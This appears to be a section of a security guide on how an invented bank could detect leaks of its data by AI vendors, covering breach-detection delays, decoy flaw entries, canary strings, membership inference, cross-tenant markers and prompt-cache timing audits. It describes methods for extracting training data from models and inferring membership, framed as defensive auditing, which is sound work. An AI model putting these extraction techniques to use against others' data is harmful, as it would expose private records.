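### How long intrusions go unnoticed

Mandiant's *M-Trends 2025* reports that the median time from the start of an intrusion to its discovery was 11 days in the cases the company investigated in 2024. Organisations that found the intruder themselves took a median of 10 days, and those told by an outside party, such as the police or a security company, took 26. When the attackers announced themselves, usually with a ransom demand, the median was 5 days. In 57% of cases, organisations first learned of the intrusion from outsiders, including the attackers.

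IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2025*, based on about 600 organisations, gives an average of 241 days to identify and contain a breach, and 267 days if it came through a supplier. These times are much longer than Mandiant's, partly because IBM includes the time to contain the breach and partly because a few very long cases raise an average much more than a median. Ransom demands also shorten Mandiant's figures, but a thief who quietly copies partner data has no reason to send one.

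Neither report includes intrusions that nobody has discovered, so the true times are probably longer. The figure for outside notices is the most relevant to the invented bank, because the bank will often depend on a vendor to tell it about a theft. If half of such notices arrive after more than 26 days, logs kept for only 30 days will often be missing the first part of the theft, so keeping them for a year would be safer.

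The AI vendor cases of 2026 are too few for statistics, and their dates have gaps.

| Incident | Who noticed first | Known delay |
|---|---|---|
| Fireworks, first break-in | Fireworks | Not published; it found the misuse on 6 October |
| Uber | Its provider | The provider told Uber two days after the theft |
| Notion | Fireworks | Not published; if the theft was on 24 October, 9 days to the first warning and 13 to the warning about customer data |
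| Cursor | Cursor's own monitoring | Not published; the tampered extension was available for about 11 hours |
| Hugging Face | Its own monitoring | Not published; the intruder moved through its systems over a weekend |

Of the three Fireworks customers, only Cursor reported finding anything itself. Cursor doesn't say whether its monitoring caught the copying of the traces or only the later use of the credentials in them. If the monitoring caught only the later use, it missed the theft from shared storage, as Uber's did.

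The delays in the table may also be unusually short. A gang that resells AI access tries stolen keys quickly and runs up large bills, so its victims find out sooner. Someone who had taken the same data to study it could have stayed hidden for much longer.

### When someone remembers a flaw

Logs, decoy keys and marked wording cannot detect a leak by someone who reads about a flaw, remembers it and tells somebody else. Suppose an engineer at the invented bank's supplier opens the report on its 12 flaws, as the job requires, and describes one of them to a friend that evening. The log shows only a normal read by an authorised person.

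The first sign of a leak may be an attack that uses a flaw before the patch is out, as with the early attempts against SharePoint in 2025. The bank knows what such an attack would look like, so for each unpatched flaw that attackers could reach over the network, it can write a rule that logs any attempt to exploit it. The rules need as much protection as the list of flaws, since each one describes a flaw.

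An early attack doesn't prove a leak, because attackers may have found the flaw on their own. Suppose each of the 40 flaws has a 2% chance of independent discovery before the bank patches it. The chance that attackers find at least one of them without any leak is then

1 − 0.98⁴⁰ ≈ 55%

An attack on one flaw is weak evidence of a leak. Attacks on five would point strongly to a leaked list, because the chance that attackers independently find five or more is about 0.1%. That figure holds only if the discoveries are unrelated, though, and an attacker who searches the software with a capable AI model might find several flaws together.

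For clearer evidence, the bank could add a decoy entry for a flaw that doesn't exist, at a long, random address that no real program uses, and watch for requests to that address. Nobody could discover the flaw independently, and a thief who passed the entry on from memory or in new words would still have to include the address. If each partner had a different decoy, the bank could also tell from a request whose copy the address came from.

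A careful thief is unlikely to be caught this way. A thief who picks one entry at random from a list of 40 real flaws and one decoy will pick the decoy about 2% of the time. Five decoys raise that to 11%, but they also make honest engineers look for five flaws that don't exist. The bank could prevent this by telling someone at each partner which entries are false, but that person might warn a thief or be the thief.

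## Testing whether a model or service reveals partner data

A data owner can test whether a system leaks by planting made-up strings in its own data, then trying to recover them through the trained model, another tenant's account or a shared cache. Recovering even one string proves that the system leaks. If the owner recovers none, the system may still leak, but the number of attempts puts an upper limit on how often.

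### Canaries in training data

A canary is a unique made-up string that a tester puts in data to see whether a model or service later reveals it. The tester actively looks for the canary, whereas a decoy sits in a live system until a thief uses it.

1. The tester writes an opening such as "The vault code is" and completes it with nine random digits.
2. The tester adds the sentence to the training data, and the developer trains the model.
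3. A program gives the model the opening and computes the probability of every possible nine-digit ending.
4. The program sorts the endings from most to least probable and finds the rank of the planted one.

The result is the canary's exposure, measured in bits:

exposure = log₂(number of possible strings) − log₂(rank)

A nine-digit number has a billion possible values, and log₂ of a billion is about 29.9. If the planted number has rank 1, its exposure is 29.9 bits, and a thief who starts with the most likely value gets it on the first guess. If it has rank 1,000, its exposure is about 19.9 bits, and the thief needs 1,000 guesses, compared with an average of 500 million without the model.

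If the model has learned nothing about the canary, the rank is random. An exposure of 10 bits or more occurs by chance in about one in 1,000 canaries, and 20 bits or more in about one in a million.

Ranking a billion strings takes a lot of computing, so testers usually compare the canary with a random sample of unused strings. With a sample of 1,000, the highest exposure they can measure is about 10 bits. That is enough to show that the model learned the canary, but not whether an attacker would need one guess or a million to find it.

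*Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models* (Noor, Lyu and Jiang, 2026) credits this measure to 2019 work by Carlini and colleagues. Noor, Lyu and Jiang planted 800 email addresses and phone numbers in the fine-tuning data of four small models, then prompted each model with the text that came before each address or number. Llama 3.2 1B revealed 64% of the strings that appeared 10 times, and Gemma 2 2B revealed 88%. Gemma 3 1B revealed almost none of them, but it revealed 62% of the strings that appeared 50 times. So a good result for one model doesn't carry over to another, even one of similar size.

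Exposure poorly predicted which canary strings the researchers extracted. An extracted canary had a higher exposure than an unextracted one only 69% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. A tester should therefore also try to extract the strings directly.

The choice of canary also affects the result. Mitchell, Andrew and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing the State-of-the-Art in Empirical Privacy Auditing*, fine-tuned a 12-billion-parameter model on emails from the energy company Enron. They added 3,000 canaries of each kind and held back another 3,000 for comparison. Texts written by a language model set to favour unusual words were the easiest to detect. Completely random tokens worked less well unless they appeared 30 times. Somewhat more ordinary text worked best for extraction. A bank that fine-tunes a model should therefore plant several kinds of canary, such as fake access keys and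 fake flaw reports.

Mitchell and colleagues recommend planting the canaries in the training run that produces the final model. The canaries stay in that model, which doesn't harm privacy because they are made up, but too many could make the model perform worse.

If a vendor offers to keep a trained model private and share only synthetic data made with it, that data also needs testing. Mitchell and colleagues trained a second model on 100,000 emails that a first model had generated. They could still detect the original canaries and complete some of them, although detection was considerably harder than with the first model.

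### Whether a record was in the training data

Membership inference tests whether a particular record was in a model's training data. The tester already has the record, so there is no need to extract it. A model usually assigns a higher probability to text it was trained on than it otherwise would, so the tester compares the model's probability for the record with that of a reference model that wasn't trained on it. A data owner could use this to check a vendor's promise not to train on the owner's data.

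Even a low false positive rate can make such a check unreliable. Suppose a tester screens 100,000 documents, of which a vendor used 200 for training. A method that flags 1% of the unused documents and 3.8% of the used ones produces 998 false positives and about 8 true positives, so more than 99% of the flagged documents were never used. Researchers therefore report how many training records an attack finds when it wrongly flags no more than 1%, or 0.1%, of the others. They also report the AUC, which is the chance that the attack scores a random training record above a random unused one (0.5 for guessing).

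Attacks on ordinary pretraining have done poorly even with unrealistic advantages. *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) used more than 4,000 reference models, which few attackers could afford to train. *OLMo-Detect* (Shi, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) tried 18 attacks on OLMo 2, a family of models with published training data. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues, 2026) repeated a late stage of the smallest OLMo 2 model's training with some documents swapped, and used the original model, whose training data was otherwise identical, as the reference.

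Fine-tuned models are much easier targets because developers often train them on a small set of examples several times. In *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Fine-Tuned Autoregressive Language Models*, Ilić, Stanojević and Cvejoski (2026) looked only at the tokens the model predicted wrongly. Even where the model is wrong, fine-tuning raises the probability of the correct token if the text was in the training set.

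| Study | Model | AUC | Training records found at 1% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hayes and colleagues | Up to 1 billion weights, ordinary pretraining | Below 0.7 | – |
| Shi and colleagues | OLMo 2, from 1 to 32 billion weights | 0.68 on average for the best attacks | – |
| Banaei and colleagues | OLMo 2 1B, document seen once | 0.77 to 0.78 | 3.8%, or 8.8% with a better statistic |
| Banaei and colleagues | OLMo 2 1B, document seen eight times | – | 79% |
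| Ilić and colleagues | GPT-2, all weights fine-tuned on encyclopedia text | 0.98 | 66.3% (14.0% at 0.1% false positives) |
| Ilić and colleagues | Llama 2 7B, fine-tuned with LoRA on news | – | 46.7% |

LoRA fine-tunes a model with fewer computing resources by training a small addition to it and leaving the original weights unchanged. When Ilić and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 on another set of news articles, the attack found 82.6% of the training records after full fine-tuning and only 1.5% after LoRA. But LoRA isn't reliable protection. Noor and colleagues used it for all four of their models and still extracted most of the frequently repeated strings from three of them.

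A vendor's training on a whole collection is far easier to detect than its training on one document. Banaei and colleagues matched documents in pairs by subject, length and difficulty, then randomly chose one from each pair for training. With 13 pairs, a test with a 5% false alarm rate would detect the training in 80% of cases. With a weaker reference, an earlier public version of the same model, the test would need 87 pairs to reach the same detection rate.

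The invented bank could copy this design by writing 100 pairs of made-up agent traces and tossing a coin to choose one trace from each pair. It would send the chosen traces to its monitoring vendor among the real ones and keep the others. If a model the vendor later trains consistently favours the traces the bank sent over those it kept, the vendor has probably trained on them.

Without such pairs, the comparison can easily mislead. Shi and colleagues found that badly matched comparison texts changed an attack's AUC by as much as 0.42. In the experiment by Banaei and colleagues, training a model on similar papers made scientific papers it had never seen more probable, and this effect was larger than the effect of training on a paper itself. A bank that compared its old code with its new code might mostly measure how the code had changed.

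An owner that planted no test strings may still have usable ones in its data. *Natural Identifiers for Privacy and Data Audits in Large Language Models* (Rossi, Marek and colleagues, 2026) uses hashes and other random identifiers that already occur in code. A tester can generate any number of new strings in the same format and check whether the model ranks the real ones unusually high. With 100 real identifiers from each collection, the test gave a positive result for every collection the models had trained on and no false alarms. A negative result was inconclusive. The new strings have to match the format exactly, since even a difference in capitalization can cause a false alarm. The bank would also have to leave out hashes of open-source packages, which a model could have learned from public code.

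Evidence that a model was trained on a record doesn't show that anyone could extract the record from it. Hayes and colleagues examined the 1,000 records that their attack rated most likely to be training data, and 713 of them were. The easiest of those to extract would still have taken more than 230,000 attempts for a 90% chance of success. If a similar test indicated that the vendor had trained on the invented bank's data, the bank would have evidence that the vendor broke its promise, but not that a third party could get the data.

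These membership tests also need the probability the model assigns to each token in the tester's text, which many services don't provide. The bank would need a contract term that lets it run the test itself or requires the vendor to run it for an auditor.

### Markers between tenants

A system that never trains on partner data can still leak it from one tenant to another. A tester can check for this by putting a unique marker in one tenant's documents, logging in as a different tenant and trying to retrieve it. Ibrahim and colleagues tested local model servers using markers with 122 random bits. They checked beforehand that each marker was absent from the place they would search, and recorded which request had carried it. A match was therefore almost certainly a leak rather than a coincidence.

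The tester should search the retrieved chunks, the requests to tools and any logs the second tenant can open, as well as the answer, because a model may receive the first tenant's text without repeating it. An exact search misses paraphrases. A made-up fact, such as the name of a module that doesn't exist, is more likely to survive rewording than a random code.

The cross-tenant leakage rate summarises the results. For tenant B trying to get tenant A's data, it is

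leakage rate from A to B = answers that reveal A's data ÷ prompts B sends to get it

The overall rate is the average over every ordered pair of tenants. Three tenants make six such pairs. If one pair leaks in 30% of attempts and the other five never leak, the overall rate is only 5%. A tester should therefore report the worst pair's rate as well as the average.

This definition comes from *Burn-After-Use for Preventing Data Leakage through a Secure Multi-Tenant Architecture* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, January 2026). The researchers simulated a company whose three tenants were its human resources, finance, and research departments. Each department had its own copy of a model and its own confidential documents, such as salary records. The researchers sent prompts from each department asking for the others' secrets, and no answer revealed any.

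That result mainly confirms that the researchers set up the separation correctly, because a model that never receives the salary records can't reveal them. The researchers also didn't report how many prompts they used, so readers can't work out how rare a leak would have to be to have escaped the test.

In the more informative part of the study, Zhang and colleagues attacked the systems around the model rather than the model itself. Two of 35 attempts to obtain a department's database credentials succeeded, and 2 of 20 log entries exposed data to the wrong department. They summarise this as a 92% success rate for the defence. With so few trials, the defence's true failure rate could be anywhere from about 1% to 19% for credentials and from about 1% to 32% for logs. But the results are consistent with the break-ins at Fireworks and its customers, which also happened through credentials and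 stored records.

### Auditing a shared cache

A shared prompt cache needs a different test because it affects how soon an answer starts but not what it contains. In their 2024 audit of commercial providers, Gu and colleagues compared response times for prompts that might be in the cache with those for new prompts, taking 250 measurements of each kind in random order. Before each attempt to find a prompt in the cache, they sent it up to 25 times so that copies would reach enough of the provider's servers. They then used a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test to measure the largest gap between the two distributions of response times.

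If the accounts share no cache, both sets come from the same distribution, and a large gap between them is very unlikely. The researchers first tested a single account, then two users in one organisation, then two organisations, moving to each new step only where they had found caching at the one before. The largest tests used about 34 million tokens, which cost between $1.69 and $8.44 for chat models at 2024 prices, so a customer can easily afford to repeat them.

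Gu and colleagues gave the providers where they had found caching at least 60 days to respond before publishing. Providers then made changes that included switching off cache sharing between organisations and updating documentation.

For Anthropic's and OpenAI's chat models, the test found cache sharing within an organisation but not between organisations, as the companies' documentation described. The test failed to detect caching on DeepSeek. The researchers knew that DeepSeek used a cache because the service reported how many tokens of each prompt came from it, but the response times showed no difference. DeepSeek kept each user's cache separate, so the test did not miss a leak, but a tester who relied on timing alone would have wrongly concluded that there was no cache.

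### How much a clean result proves

Let *p* be the chance that a single attempt produces a leak. The chance that *n* independent attempts produce none is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest *p* that is still compatible with a clean result, at 95% confidence, is the one that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3.

| Independent attempts without a leak | Highest leak rate still plausible |
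|---|---|
| 30 | 10% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% |

A limit of 0.1% may not be low enough. An attacker who can send 10,000 prompts could still expect up to 10 leaks, and one is enough if it contains a working password.

The attempts also have to be independent. Sending the same question 3,000 times to a model that always gives the same answer amounts to one attempt. Noor and colleagues extracted none of the planted strings in 9,600 attempts when they fine-tuned with differential privacy at an ε of 5. That would limit the rate to about 0.03% if the attempts were independent and the strings equally at risk, but the attempts used the same 800 strings in 12 training runs, and most of the strings had 10 copies or fewer. For strings with 50 copies, which are the most at risk, there were 240 attempts per model, so the limit is about 1.25% at best.

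That protection reduced Llama 3.2 1B's accuracy from 79% to 47% on a language test with three possible answers. Yu and colleagues reported a much smaller loss for a different model in 2021.

The limit applies only to the attacks the tester tried. Noor and colleagues warn that better prompts or more samples might have recovered something, and Mitchell and colleagues say an audit that finds little leakage is necessary but often insufficient. A real attacker can keep changing methods after the test ends.

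A test can also miss leaks, as the DeepSeek case suggests. If it detects only half of them, 3,000 attempts with no detected leak put the upper limit on the leak rate at 0.2% rather than 0.1%. The tester can check for missed leaks by deliberately creating one. For example, the invented bank could briefly give the supplier's test account access to one marked document and confirm that the test finds it.

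### A test schedule for the invented bank

The bank should put its markers in test documents, so that no engineer wastes time on a flaw that doesn't exist, and give those documents the same access rights as the list of 40 flaws. The canary test applies only if the bank decides to fine-tune a model.

| When | What the invented bank does | What should stop the work |
|---|---|---|
| Before launch | Asks 3,000 different questions from the supplier's account about documents that only the bank may read | A marker in any answer, retrieved chunk or log |
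| Before launch | Compares response times and cached-token counts between its own account and the supplier's | Any sign of a shared cache |
| Before launch, if it fine-tunes | Plants canaries in the final training run, some once and some 40 times, like the repeated password | Any extracted canary, or exposures too high for chance |
| Before launch | Sends the monitoring vendor one trace from each of the 100 pairs | Nothing yet, because the bank needs the pairs later |
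| After each change to the model | Repeats the 3,000 questions, and the canary test if the change involved training | The same results as before launch |
| After each change to the index or its access rights | Repeats the 3,000 questions, after a deliberate leak to check that the test works | A marker, or a failure to find the deliberate leak |
| At exit | Asks for deleted traces by their identifiers, tries every key the vendor held, and runs the pair test on any model the vendor has trained | Any trace returned, any working key, or a clear preference for the traces it sent |

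A program can ask the questions and search the answers for the markers, so repeating the test after every change costs little more than the tokens. The test is worth repeating even after small changes. For example, an administrator who rebuilds the index over a weekend may forget to copy the access rights. Without a new test, the first sign of the mistake would be a supplier's engineer reading about the other 28 flaws.

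The last test may have to wait, because a vendor can train on old traces months after the contract ends. Later training doesn't necessarily remove the evidence. After Banaei and colleagues put their model through the usual final training stages for an assistant, 89% of the average effect remained. The bank should keep the 100 unsent traces private after exit, since a trace that reaches the vendor or the public web is no longer a fair comparison.
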